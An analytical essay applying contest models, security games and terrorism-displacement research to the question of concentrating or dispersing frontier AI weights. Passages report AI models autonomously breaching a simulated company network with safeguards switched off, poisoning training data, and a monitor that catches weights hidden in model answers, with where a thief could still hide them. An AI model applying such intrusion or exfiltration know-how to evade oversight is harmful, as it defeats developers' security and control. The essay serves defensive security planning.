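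The standard game also ends after one attack. An and Tambe apply this to terrorism, where attacks are rare, carefully planned and very damaging. But someone who copies files may leave no trace and can return for more, and a failed intruder can often try again. Suppose an attacker makes five independent attempts, moving to a new site after each success, while the guard keeps to the same rotation. Under additive loss, one site then has a lower expected loss than five if the guard stops more than 67% of attacks, rather than the 83% needed when there is only one attack, because the attacker can now steal from all five sites in turn. Neither arrangement is safe, since a guard who stops 83% of attacks still leaves an expected loss of 60% for one site and 83% for five.

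Taylor and colleagues point out that defences against computer intrusion are in some ways easier to evaluate than airport patrols. Attacks are frequent, analysts can often tell afterwards which alarms were false and which attacks they missed, and a company can try several detection methods on the same live data. This helps a company evaluate its defences against ordinary crime, but much less against a rare operation by a leading intelligence agency, which the company may never discover.

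Attackers may also be unable to see the schedule. An outsider can watch a checkpoint from a parked car but can't easily find out which access logs a security team reviews. Planning for an attacker who knows the schedule usually does no harm even if the attacker can't see it. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier result for guards who can leave out any site on their route: the best schedule against an attacker who knows the coverages is also an equilibrium strategy against one who has to choose without knowing them.

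If guards can't skip sites, the favourable tie-break may fail. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, a single guard either patrols a route through three sites or stands at a fourth. A successful attack on a site along the route gains the attacker 1, 2 or 3, depending on the site, and the attacker loses the same amount if it meets the guard. When the guard is on the route half the time, an attack on any of the three has an expected payoff of zero for the attacker. The defender would gain 100 by stopping an attack on the site worth 2 and lose nothing if the attack succeeded. In the strong equilibrium, the attacker chooses this site, which gives the defender an expected payoff of 50.

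No small change to the schedule can achieve that, because the guard covers either all three sites or none of them. If the guard spends slightly less time on the route, the attacker prefers the site worth 3, and if the guard spends slightly more, the attacker prefers the site worth 1, where it loses least if it fails. The site worth 2 is never the attacker's single best choice, so the defender can count on only 0 instead of 50. A different schedule, with the guard on the route 64% of the time, can secure about 8.8 by drawing the attack to the fourth site.

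Guo and colleagues also generated random games with 100 sites and one guard, in which the defender could make only 15% to 30% of the sites the attacker's single best choice. They warn that the problem could affect air marshals, who can't skip one flight in a connected series. It seems to matter less at Los Angeles airport, where Taylor and colleagues found similar results for the dog patrols whether the attacker broke ties in the defender's favour, against it or at random. A monitoring system that covers a fixed group of computers together is more like the air marshals' connected flights than the dog patrols. The problem doesn't affect the comparison of one site with *n* equal sites, because the defender doesn't mind which of several identical sites the attacker chooses.

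### Security games for AI oversight

*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using security games to oversee AI. The defender is an auditor, an evaluator or a company that deploys models, and it has too little time or computing power to check everything.

During training, the targets are the data and human feedback that shape a model. Attackers can corrupt these with little effort. Kim and colleagues cite research in which about 250 poisoned examples were enough, even as models and datasets grew. During evaluation, the targets are fields of use such as coding, medicine and law, and the defender decides how to divide its reviewers among them. After release, the targets are the tasks people give AI systems, and the defender decides which model should handle each one. The attacker at that stage may be a malicious user or may stand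 for the worst possible failure.

Weight storage is not among the targets. The game suits the reviewers better than it suits the protections around stored weights, because reviewers can move between tasks while many of those protections have to run all the time.

The paper is a proposal and contains no experiments. Kim and colleagues concede that no attacker would see the whole auditing schedule, but as a precaution they assume one would, since an attacker might learn which contributors the auditors tend to recheck. They also acknowledge that the payoffs would be hard to estimate, because the defender would have to know how much harm each piece of corrupted data could do. To support the approach, they say earlier security games saved the US government over $100 million, but that figure doesn't measure how many attacks the games stopped.

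A similar game could still apply to one part of weight security. Staff who monitor access to the weights can't investigate every login, so they could pick logins at random, choosing more often from the accounts that would be most useful to a thief.

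## How attackers choose sites and effort

The fixed-budget model and the standard security game both assume a single attack of fixed strength on one site, by an attacker with no other way to reach its goal. Real attackers decide how many sites to try, how much effort to spend on each and whether to use another method instead. Each of these decisions can change how one site compares with several.

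### One site or all five

Suppose five sites each have a defence of 10, the attacker has 5 units of effort, and the lottery rule decides every attack. This example is an original calculation. If the attacker puts all 5 units into one site, that site falls with probability 5/15, or about 33%. If the attacker puts 1 unit into each site, each falls with probability 1/11, and the probability that at least one falls is 1 − (10/11)⁵, or about 38%.

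| Sites attacked | Attack effort at each | Chance that at least one falls (weakest-link loss) | Average share of sites lost (additive loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 33.3% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 36.0% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 1 | 37.9% | 9.1% |

Spreading a fixed effort across sites helps the attacker only slightly, so a defender who wrongly guesses how the attacker will divide it makes only a small error. The error is much larger if a second attack doesn't reduce the effort available for the first. An attacker who could put an effort of 5 into every site at once would get into at least one of them 87% of the time.

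So it matters whether attack effort is scarce. A recruited insider can usually work at only one company, while the same software can be used against many. When effort isn't scarce, the cost of each further operation determines how many the thief attempts. Suppose there are five sites, an operation against each has an independent 20% chance of success, and the weights are worth $50 million to the thief. The first operation adds $10 million to the thief's expected gain. The second adds $8 million, because it matters only if the first fails, and the fifth adds $4.1 million. If each operation costs $7 million, the thief tries two sites and succeeds 36% of the time. If each costs less than $4.1 million, the thief tries all five and succeeds 67% of the time.

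Mathews and Lowenberg (2012), in *The Interdependence Between Homeland Security Efforts of a State*, model an attacker who pays a fixed cost for any attack, plus a cost that grows with the attack's size. The attacker strikes one of two targets or neither. They give two possible reasons for ruling out attacks on both: the fixed cost of the second attack might be too high, or the second attack might add too little. Software that lowers the fixed cost of repeating an attack undermines the first reason. The second reason applies only partly to a thief who needs one copy of the weights, because a further attempt is still valuable if the first one fails.

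Some attackers want several targets for their combined effect. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, prove that an attacker who is risk-seeking about damage may strike two targets even if neither would be worth attacking alone. They suggest this could help explain the four targets of 11 September 2001 and the ten bombs on Madrid commuter trains in 2004. Combined effect is a plausible motive for a saboteur, but not for a thief choosing among interchangeable models.

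### When defence provokes and when it deters

In Zhuang and Bier's model, the attacker sees the defence and then decides how much effort to put into the attack. Extra defence makes each unit of effort less effective. The attacker may compensate with more effort, or it may conclude that the target is no longer worth attacking.

Their main example uses a version of the lottery rule. With attack effort *a* and defence *d*, the chance of damage is

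*a* / (10 × (*a* + *d* + *c*))

where *c* is the security the site has before anyone spends money on it. The factor of 10 keeps the chance below 10%, which lets Zhuang and Bier simply add it to the risk of a natural disaster, the other threat in their model. If success is worth *v_A* to the attacker, its best response is √(*v_A* × (*d* + *c*) / 10) − (*d* + *c*), or zero if that is negative.

The attacker's behaviour then depends on its prize, *v_A*. If *v_A* is at most 10 times *c*, the attacker never attacks. If *v_A* is between 10 and 40 times *c*, each added unit of defence reduces the attacker's effort. Above 40 times *c*, the attacker's effort first rises and then falls as defence increases. The table applies the formula to a site with *c* = 1 and *v_A* = 200.

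| Defence | Attack effort | Chance of damage | Chance of damage if attack effort stayed at 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 4 | 5.0 | 5.0% | 4.1% |
| 9 | 4.1 | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| 14 | 2.3 | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| 19 | 0 | 0% | 1.5% |

Up to a defence of about 11, the attacker's reaction makes the defence less effective than it would be if the attacker's effort were fixed. Beyond that, the reaction makes it more effective. In this example, the extra effort never outweighs the extra defence, so the chance of damage falls with each increase in defence. A modest increase in security can therefore be expected to achieve less if it provokes the attacker into more effort, but this is not a reason to avoid it.

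Attack effort is highest when it equals the site's total protection, *d* + *c*. In the plain lottery contest, where *c* is zero, effort peaks when the defence is a quarter of the attacker's prize, and an attack then succeeds half the time. Adding defence therefore increases attack effort at a site where an attack is more likely to succeed than fail, and reduces it where an attack is more likely to fail.

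Deterrence also depends on the attacker seeing the defence first. Zhuang and Bier compare simultaneous choices with a defender who moves first, for a site worth 25 to the attacker and 500 to the defender, with *c* = 1. If both sides choose at once, their formulas give a defence of 1.27 and an attack of 0.11, and the defender's spending and expected loss add up to 3.65. A defender who openly commits to spending 1.5 deters the attack completely, so the total cost is 1.5. This can't happen when both sides choose at once, because a defender who expected no attack would spend nothing. If the site is also worth 500 to the attacker, deterrence would cost 49. The defender then does better by spending 11.5 and accepting a 5% chance of damage, which brings spending and expected loss to 36.5.

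With several targets, the results depend on how the attacker's costs rise with effort. If every unit of effort costs the same, each target is a separate contest. If each additional unit costs more than the last, effort spent on one target makes attacking the others more costly. In Zhuang and Bier's two-target example, if the first target were the only one, the attacker would put in an effort of 1 and the defender would choose a defence of 1. When a second target worth 30 times as much to the attacker is added, the attacker puts all its effort there, and the defender stops guarding the first target against attack.

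They conclude, as Bier did in an earlier account, that hardening becomes less cost-effective as the number of targets grows. They offer this as a qualitative result because the inputs are hard to estimate in practice.

### How much the attack must grow to cancel a merger

Suppose the defender in the five-site example merges the sites into one with the combined defence of 50. If attack effort stays at 5, the chance of success under weakest-link loss falls from 37.9% to 5/55, or 9.1%. To get back to 37.9%, the attacker would have to raise its effort to 30.5, about six times the original. An attacker who would have concentrated on one of the five sites would need a fivefold increase, to 25, to restore its own earlier chance of success.

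Under additive loss, the expected loss is 9.1% both before and after the merger, so any increase in effort makes the merger harmful. If effort doubles to 10, the expected loss rises to 16.7%. If the attacker can strike only one site, the merger is harmful even without extra effort, because the loss rises from 6.7% to 9.1%.

For assets that partly replace one another, the break-even point depends on the exponent *g* from the earlier rule.

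| *g* | Expected loss with five sites | Attack effort at which the merged site does equally badly | Multiple of the original effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (weakest-link) | 37.9% | 30.5 | 6.1 |
| 0.5 | 18.3% | 11.2 | 2.2 |
| 1 (additive) | 9.1% | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 1.3 | 0.25 |

Anyone who argues that a single national AI project would provoke more attacks is making a claim about the last column and needs to say how large the increase would be.

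The attacker's best response indicates how likely a given increase in effort is. Under weakest-link loss, an attacker would choose to put 1 into each of the five sites if its prize were about 17.7. At that prize it wouldn't attack the merged site, because the defence of 50 is greater than the prize. It would start to attack once the prize passed 50. It would put in 30.5 only if the prize reached about 130, more than seven times the original, and gathering five copies of one model in one place doesn't raise the model's value that much.

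Under additive loss, the attacker would put 1 into each site if the five together were worth 60.5 to it. If the merged site is also worth 60.5, the attacker's best response is still 5 in total, so the merger makes no difference. But if the merged site is worth 10% more than the five sites together, attack effort rises by 54% to 7.7, and the expected loss rises from 9.1% to 13.3%. Effort rises this much because the defence of 50 is close to the level that would deter the attacker completely, so a slightly larger prize makes a barely worthwhile attack much more attractive.

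A fixed cost per attack, as in Mathews and Lowenberg's model, also counts against merging the sites. In the additive example, the attacker's expected gain, net of the cost of effort, is 0.1 from each small site and 0.5 from the merged one. If each attack also had a fixed cost of 0.3, the attacker would leave the five small sites alone but attack the merged one. Separate assets can therefore be safe because each is too small to be worth attacking, but they lose this protection as the fixed cost falls.

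### After the metal detectors

When governments have hardened one kind of target, attackers have often turned to another, a reaction known as displacement. In the best-known study, *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) used quarterly counts of transnational terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988, grouped by type of attack. Their statistical model predicts the count of each type from the recent counts of all the types, and they used it to test whether the counts shifted after a policy took effect.

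Metal detectors in airports reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but other hostage-takings and assassinations increased. In the long run, fortifying embassies also led fewer attackers to seize buildings and more to assassinate people. The American "get tough" policy of the 1980s, which included two laws and a raid on Libya, had no noticeable long-term effect on attacks against American interests.

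The fall in hijackings was probably large. Landes's *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1960-1976* used data up to 1972 to forecast that, without compulsory passenger screening, there would have been 41 to 67 additional hijackings between 1973 and 1976, a period in which 11 occurred. The forecast assumes that the chance of catching a hijacker would have stayed at its 1972 level. It covers only hijackings, so it doesn't show what the deterred hijackers did instead.

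*The Effectiveness of Counter‐Terrorism Strategies* (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006) found only seven moderately rigorous evaluations among more than 20,000 studies of terrorism. CrimeSolutions, a US government database of crime prevention research, summarises the paper's pooled results from five studies of airport security. Tighter security led to about 6.25 fewer hijackings per period and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. The combined effect was not statistically significant.

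Those figures are consistent with full displacement, but they don't prove it. A real reduction can still produce a result that is not significant, especially with five studies that draw on much the same years. The totals also count a hijacking and an assassination as one event each, although the harm can be very different.

Brandt and Sandler (2010), in *What Do Transnational Terrorists Target?*, used a model to estimate when the rate of attacks jumped for each of four types of target: officials, the military, businesses and private parties. As authorities became better at stopping attacks on officials and the military, terrorists turned to businesses and private parties, and private parties became the preferred target. Brandt and Sandler also report that terrorists came to want more carnage and that fundamentalist groups became dominant. Both changes would have drawn attacks towards civilians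 even if officials and the military had not become harder to attack.

Other evidence limits how far the finding extends. In *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018) tested whether security measures inside the United States after September 2001 pushed attacks onto American targets abroad. They found no support for this and concluded that the measures had a large influence on targets inside and outside the country. In a study of how terrorists choose targets, Polo reports that the New People's Army in the Philippines aimed 73% of its attacks between 1990 and 2007 at government officials, police and property. An attacker that strongly prefers one kind of target may keep attacking it even when easier ones are available.

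Airports throughout the United States had metal detectors, so hijackers could not simply move to an unprotected American airport. The studies mostly measure a change of method. A defender who protects five sites equally can expect attackers to change methods too, because equal protection removes the advantage of choosing one site over another but leaves other methods open.

### Copying a model without its weights

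An attacker who wants a rival's AI model can use distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. This requires access to the public service but not to the weights. In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and Federal Bureau of Investigation warned about distillation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The warning names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

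According to the agencies, these companies have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They have queried versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, among other models. They reach the models through the developers' own interfaces, cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies that conceal where a request comes from. Teams of developers also share premium subscriptions to save money. The agencies say this has made development much faster and lowered its cost. They add that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the true cost of the data it took.

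The campaigns resemble an attack on every site more than an attack on one. The companies try to take the best features of each American model, so a second victim gives them something the first didn't. They also switch automatically to another route when a developer blocks one, which is displacement within a single operation.

The advisory doesn't show that anyone chose distillation because the weights were too well guarded. Distillation may have been cheaper from the start. It also leaves the attacker with its own model, which has learned some of the original's abilities, rather than with the original itself.

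Even an inferior alternative can greatly change the value of hardening. In the lottery contest, an attacker who responds optimally to a defence of *d* expects a net gain of (√*v_A* − √*d*)². The attacker prefers the alternative once that gain falls below the alternative's value. In the table, the weights are worth 100 to the attacker.

| Net value of the alternative | Defence at which the attacker gives up theft |
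|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 4 | 64 |
| 9 | 49 |
| 25 | 25 |

If the attacker has an alternative worth 9% of the prize, the defender needs roughly half as much defence, and if the alternative is worth 25%, a quarter as much. Raising a low outside option has the same effect in Bier's model.

Deterring a theft doesn't spare the defender the full loss from it, because the attacker does something else harmful instead. If distillation is worth 25 to the attacker and the defence is just under 25, the attacker still tries to steal the weights and succeeds half the time. If a theft would mean a loss of 200 for the defender, the expected loss is about 100. Slightly more defence makes the attacker switch to distillation, which helps the defender only if the loss from distillation is less than 100.

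The table also assumes that the attacker has to choose between distillation and theft, but a company can distil a model while an intelligence agency tries to steal it. Distillation then makes theft less valuable but does not replace it. If a distilled model already provides 25 of the 100, the weights are worth only another 75, and the defence needed to deter theft is 75 rather than 25. This case seems more realistic for a state with large resources.

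In both cases, making distillation less useful increases the incentive to steal weights. The agencies recommend that developers detect suspicious use, share information about it, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so that the distillers gain less. If such measures cut the value of distillation from 25 to 9, the defence needed to deter theft rises from 25 to 49 for an attacker who must choose between distillation and theft, and from 75 to 91 for one who can do both. Developers who make distillation less useful may therefore need to spend more on protecting weights.

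### A network for $168

A December 2026 result from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, bears on how many sites an attacker will try. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a cyber range, a simulated company network that an AI model has to break into by itself. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps over five months and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

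| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Five GPT-6.2 Astra runs at the median cost would total $840, which is within RAND's rough limit of $1,000 for an amateur's operation. If real intrusions cost about as much, computing costs would no longer give an attacker a reason to stop after one or two sites.

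The test left out much of what makes a real operation hard. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes a network with automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though still no login credentials. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users. AISI nevertheless regards the result as a minimum for what the models can do.

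AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to bypass those safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Refusals hinder criminals who depend on a public service, but not a state with its own comparable model.

The absence of defenders is the most important gap, because the main drawback of another attempt may be the risk of discovery. In the example with weights worth $50 million, a fifth operation is worthwhile unless the risk of being caught adds more than $4.1 million in expected costs. An intelligence agency that already has secret access to one site could easily lose more than that if a clumsy attempt at another raised the alarm. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found almost no progress in evading detection, with a success rate of 52% for Astra and 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also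 found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, although Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of others.

One model failed every time and two succeeded in every completed run, which looks more like the auction contest than the lottery. All the runs were against the same network, so they don't show how success would vary between networks. But if five sites had the same design, a model that could break into one could probably break into all of them, and a model that failed at one would gain little by trying the rest. Trying every site is most useful when the sites differ and the attacker can't tell in advance which is weakest.

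An attack on every site is therefore becoming the right assumption for intrusions that software can carry out, at least against ordinary company networks. There is still too little evidence to assume the same for a closely monitored store of weights. Attacks that depend on recruiting an employee or entering a building still require scarce people, and an attacker will probably concentrate them on a few sites.

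The case for consolidation under weakest-link loss is stronger when repeating an attack at another site takes little extra effort. If the attacker can put 5 units of effort into each of the five sites, and each site has a defence of 10, it gets into at least one 87% of the time. If the sites are merged into one with a defence of 50, an attack using all 25 units succeeds 33% of the time. The attacker would need about 330 units, 13 times as many, to get back to 87%.

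Under additive loss, the five sites have an expected loss of 33%, and the merged site has the same expected loss only if five attacks on it are as effective as one attack five times as strong. But attacks by five copies of the same software may well find the same flaws and fail at the same obstacles. If the extra copies add nothing, the merged site faces an effective attack strength of only 5 and its expected loss is 9%, so merging sites can reduce expected loss even when the value of each asset is entirely separate.

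## Costs per site and defences that sites share

So far we have assumed that a defender can split a defence of 50 into five defences of 10 without losing anything. In practice, every extra site needs its own fence, alarms and night shift, and people who favour consolidation often point to that expense. But a defender can design some protections once and use them at every site, which makes extra sites cheaper to defend.

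A fixed cost is one a site has to pay whatever it holds, such as a control room staffed around the clock. A size-related cost, such as background checks on employees, grows with the site's staff and hardware. Shared defence protects all the sites at once, and intelligence work is the standard example.

### A fixed cost at every site

The effect of a fixed cost on the choice between one site and several is easy to get wrong. This original calculation adds one to the earlier budget example, in which a site with spending *x* falls with probability e^(−*x*) and the attacker strikes once. Suppose each site has to pay *F* before any further spending reduces its risk. A single site then has *B* − *F* left from the budget, and each of *n* sites has *B*/*n* − *F*. The expected losses are

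one site: *V* × e^(−(*B* − *F*))

*n* sites: *V* × (1/*n*)^*g* × e^(−(*B*/*n* − *F*))

The fixed cost multiplies both losses by e^*F*, so the break-even budget does not change. For five sites with additive loss, it is still about 2.0. Five sites pay five times as much in fixed costs, but the attacker strikes only one of them, and that site has *F* less to spend on defence, just as a single site would.

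This changes once the budget is smaller than *n* × *F*, because the defender can no longer protect every site. The attacker strikes an unprotected site and the defender loses *V* × (1/*n*)^*g* for certain, so protecting only some of the sites would waste money. The table uses a budget of 3.

| Fixed cost per site | Loss with one site | Loss with five sites, additive | Loss with five sites, weakest-link |
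|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% of *V* | 11% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 18% | 90% |
| 1 | 14% | 20% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 20% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 20% | 100% |

Under additive loss, a high fixed cost favours dispersal, which is the opposite of the usual claim. One attack on five unprotected sites can take only a fifth of the total, while a higher fixed cost leaves less of the budget for defending a single site. When five sites are too expensive to protect, one site does better only if the budget *B* is greater than *F* + *g* × ln(*n*), where *F* is the fixed cost. With a fixed cost of 1.5, the break-even budget is 3.1 instead of 2.0.

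Under weakest-link loss, the usual claim holds up better. The single site's advantage is greatest when the fixed costs of five sites would use up the whole budget. At a fixed cost of 0.6, the expected loss is 9% with one site and 100% with five. At higher fixed costs the advantage shrinks, and it disappears once the defender can't afford to protect even one site.

These figures assume that a defender can operate a site without paying *F*. If *F* is the price of power and a building, a defender with less than *n* × *F* can't open *n* sites.

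The usual claim also holds for a defender who must bring every site up to a set standard. Holding a site's risk to 5% takes about 3 units plus the fixed cost, so one site costs 3 + *F* and five cost 15 + 5*F*. A company that has promised to keep its weights only at SL4 sites is in this position, so it saves money with each site it closes.

Size-related costs reduce what the defender can spend on defence by the same amount, however many sites hold the assets. If the assets need 1 unit of upkeep in total, the break-even budget rises by 1. With a budget of 2.5 and no upkeep, the expected loss under additive loss is 8% for one site and 12% for five. With the upkeep, it is 22% for one site and 15% for five. A cost that is the same for both arrangements can therefore reverse the choice between them, because a defender with less to spend on defence has more reason to disperse.

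Nobody has good figures to put into these formulas. Bier and Jamshidi (2010), in *Cost-effectiveness of Investments in Defense of Critical Infrastructure*, compared risk scores before and after security spending at sites in Wisconsin, which had spent between nothing and $485,000 each. Other things being equal, every extra $100,000 was associated with a 17% smaller reduction in risk. They think this is because some sites got far better value than others, not because spending made sites less safe. Sites with high initial risk scores gained most, perhaps because they still had cheap improvements to make. The scores came from risk-assessment software, so they measure what the software's designers thought an attacker would find difficult.

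### Protecting every site at once

In the second version of his model, Powell lets the government spend on border defence, intelligence or counterterrorist operations as well as on individual sites. Haphuriwat and Bier (2011), in *Trade-offs between target hardening and overarching protection*, call these shared defences overarching protection and model how to divide a budget between them and hardening single targets. Officials struggle to divide the budget because they can't easily compare a stronger gate with a lower chance of a weapon being smuggled across the border. When Haphuriwat and Bier applied the model to important assets in Wisconsin, its allocation was in some cases substantially better than the historical one.

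The earlier budget example can show why the number of sites matters here. Let *h* be the effect of one shared unit at each site, compared with one unit spent at that site alone. Spreading a unit equally over *n* sites adds 1/*n* to the defence of each, while a shared unit adds *h* to all of them. Shared defence is therefore the better buy when

*h* > 1/*n*

With two sites, a unit of shared defence has to be more than half as effective at each site as a unit of local defence. The threshold falls to 20% with five sites and 2% with fifty. Intelligence work that does little for any one site can still be the best use of the money if there are many sites.

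When *h* is above 20%, a defender of five sites who spends the whole budget on shared defence has an expected weakest-link loss of *V* × e^(−*hB*), compared with *V* × e^(−*B*) for a single site. Under additive loss, one site has a lower expected loss than *n* sites only when *B* is greater than ln(*n*) / (1 − *h*).

| Effect of a shared unit, *h* | Weakest-link loss with five sites, budget of 3 | Break-even budget for five sites, additive loss |
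|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | 55% | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 22% | 3.2 |
| 0.8 | 9% | 8.0 |
| 1 | 5% | None; five sites always do better |

A single site with the same budget has an expected loss of 5% in every row. So if all spending can be shared at full effect, five weakest-link sites are as safe as one against a single attack, and the usual argument against having many sites no longer applies. If the assets have separate value, five sites are better than one at any budget.

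If an attacker can try again, the risk depends on how the sites share a defence. Five sites that use the same lock design may each give the attacker a fresh chance, so a 5% risk at each site becomes a 23% chance of losing at least one. A shared border is a single obstacle. An attacker it stops reaches none of the sites, so the risk stays at 5%, but one who gets across may reach all of them. That is acceptable for weakest-link assets, where the first loss is already total, but bad for spare copies, which are supposed to fail separately.

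In practice, shared defences often cover only some sites. An emergency service may serve one city, and better security at a port helps mainly the places near it. Yolmeh, Baykal-Gürsoy and Bier model this in *A Decomposable Resource Allocation Model with Generalized Overarching Protections*, with protection at three levels: the single asset, the city and a group of cities. An attack succeeds only if it gets through every level that covers its target, and the attacker chooses the asset with the highest expected damage.

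In the numerical example, the same reduction in risk costs ten times as much at city level as at a single asset, and a hundred times as much at country level. As the number of assets per city grows, the best allocation shifts money from single assets to the shared city and country levels, until adding more assets no longer changes the proportions. When the number of cities grows instead, country-level protection takes a larger share and city-level protection a smaller one, while spending on single assets first rises and then falls.

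Making city-level protection a quarter cheaper was enough to change this last pattern, and Yolmeh and colleagues warn that the model is particularly sensitive to estimates of cost-effectiveness, which are often uncertain. The general rule that more sites make shared defence more attractive is much more reliable than any particular division of a budget.

### An outer layer and an inner one

Sites can also share an outer layer of defence in front of their own, like a perimeter wall around locked buildings. Hausken (2014), in *Individual versus overarching protection and attack of assets*, models this as two contests, and the attacker has to win both. The two sides either choose all their efforts at once or fight over the outer layer first, and then over the individual assets only if the attacker gets through. Under reasonable assumptions, including that luck matters at least as much as in the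 lottery contest, the defender prefers two layers and the attacker prefers one.

An invented example shows the rough size of the effect. In the lottery contest, a defender who spread 10 units over five sites lost at least one of them 87% of the time to an attacker with 5 units. Suppose the defender instead puts 5 units into a shared outer layer and 1 into each site. The attacker does best by spending about 3.2 units on the outer layer and spreading the rest over the sites, and succeeds 31% of the time. That is slightly better for the defender than putting all 10 units into a single layer at one site, which falls 33% of the time. But if the defender splits the 10 units equally between two layers at one site, the site falls only 11% of the time. Layering therefore narrows the gap between one site and five but does not close it.

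Levitin and Hausken (2012) study a similar arrangement in which both sides have limited budgets. They consider systems that fail when any one part falls and systems that fail only when every part does. In *Optimal defense with variable number of overarching and individual protections*, Levitin, Hausken and Dai (2014) let the defender put outer layers around groups of parts, so a defender can choose something between one layer around everything and a separate layer around each site.

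Some shared effort strengthens each site's own defence rather than forming a separate layer. A museum might train one guard to protect paintings, another to protect jewellery, or a general guard to protect both. The general guard's work adds to the specialists' work, but a thief still faces one contest for each collection, not two in a row. Hausken (2019), in *Special versus General Protection and Attack of Two Assets*, finds a price rule for this case. Suppose a unit of specialist effort costs 3 for the paintings and 5 for the jewellery. If a unit of general effort costs 3 or less, the museum should buy only general effort. If it costs 8 or more, the museum should buy only specialist effort. In between, it should buy general effort for both collections and add specialist effort for the paintings, where specialists cost less.

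### When splitting a system repays its cost

Reliability engineers start with one system, such as a power station, and ask how much it is worth paying to split it into parts that a single attack can't destroy together. They call this separation, and they can achieve it by moving the parts away from each other, putting them in different casings or giving them different power supplies.

In *Efficiency of Even Separation of Parallel Elements with Variable Contest Intensity*, Hausken and Levitin (2008) assume that the defender and attacker each divide a fixed resource equally among the parts. As in the neutral benchmark, separation doesn't help under additive loss even if it is free, so any money spent on it is wasted.

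Scattering can still help a defender who is weaker than the attacker if it makes luck matter more. A large factory covers so much ground that even inaccurate missiles hit it, so the side with more resources usually wins. Small, scattered workshops are harder to hit, and chance plays a larger part. In the formula, scattering lowers the exponent *m*, to which the model raises both sides' efforts. If the attacker has 2 units of effort and the defender 1, lowering *m* from 2 to 1 reduces the defender's risk from 80% to 67%. A defender with 3 units against 2 would be worse off, since its risk would rise from 31% to 40%.

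Solving their condition gives the most that separation can cost before it stops being worthwhile. With defence *d*, attack *a*, and an exponent that changes from *m* to *m*′, the limit is

*d* − *a* × (*d*/*a*)^(*m*/*m*′)

For the weaker defender in the example, this is half of its whole budget.

If one surviving part is enough, separation is worth far more, and the acceptable cost rises with the number of parts. When the two sides have equal resources and *m* stays at 1, the model implies that a defender could spend up to 59% of its budget on splitting a system into two parts, and up to 85% on splitting it into five. The remaining 15% would protect each part very poorly, but the attacker would have to destroy all five.

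Hausken and Levitin acknowledge that separating sites can raise or lower *m*. Distance may hide a site from an attacker or make it easier to see and reach. A planner would have to judge the effect case by case, and under additive loss the answer depends on whether *m* rises or falls.

### Checking a model's answers for hidden weights

An attacker who controls a server that runs a model can hide pieces of the weights in the answers the server sends to users. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to limit such leaks. The code is public, and a company can use the same software at every site where it runs its models.

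The method works because a model's answers are almost reproducible. A language model picks each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. The company logs every question, answer and seed. A separate machine takes a random sample of the logged answers and works out which tokens a trusted copy of the model would have chosen with the same seed. Because computers round numbers slightly differently, more than one token would pass the check in about 2% of positions. Any other mismatch is suspicious, so a thief who wants to avoid detection can hide data only in those positions.

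On a model with 30 billion weights, this limited the hidden data to less than 0.5% of what the answers could otherwise carry, which makes theft at least 200 times slower. If a model takes up one terabyte and the servers send out about that much text in a day, a thief would need more than 200 days instead of one. By then the company might have discovered the intrusion or replaced the model. The paper gives two false-alarm rates, 1% in its abstract and 0.01% in its introduction, which would mean very different workloads for the staff who investigate the alarms.

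Checking an answer also costs less than producing it, because the machine can examine all the tokens of a finished answer at once, whereas the original server had to produce them one after another. But the amount of checking grows with traffic, so sites can share the cost of the design, while the cost of running it depends on size.

The protection depends on how much traffic the thief controls. Suppose a company divides its terabyte a day equally among five sites. A thief inside one site would need over 1,000 days, and a thief inside all five would still need 200. For this method of theft, spreading the service across sites slows a thief who can enter only one of them.

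The defence doesn't block every route for stealing weights. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the attacker can't walk out with a disk, upload the weights from an employee's laptop or send signals through the timing of answers. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the logs or the checking machine. That machine needs its own copy of the weights, which gives attackers another place to steal them from, though a company can cut the machine off from outside networks. The experiments used models of 3 to 30 billion weights and ordinary chat questions. An attacker could leak data faster by choosing questions that allow more possible tokens in the answer.

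### Clearing out bomb material

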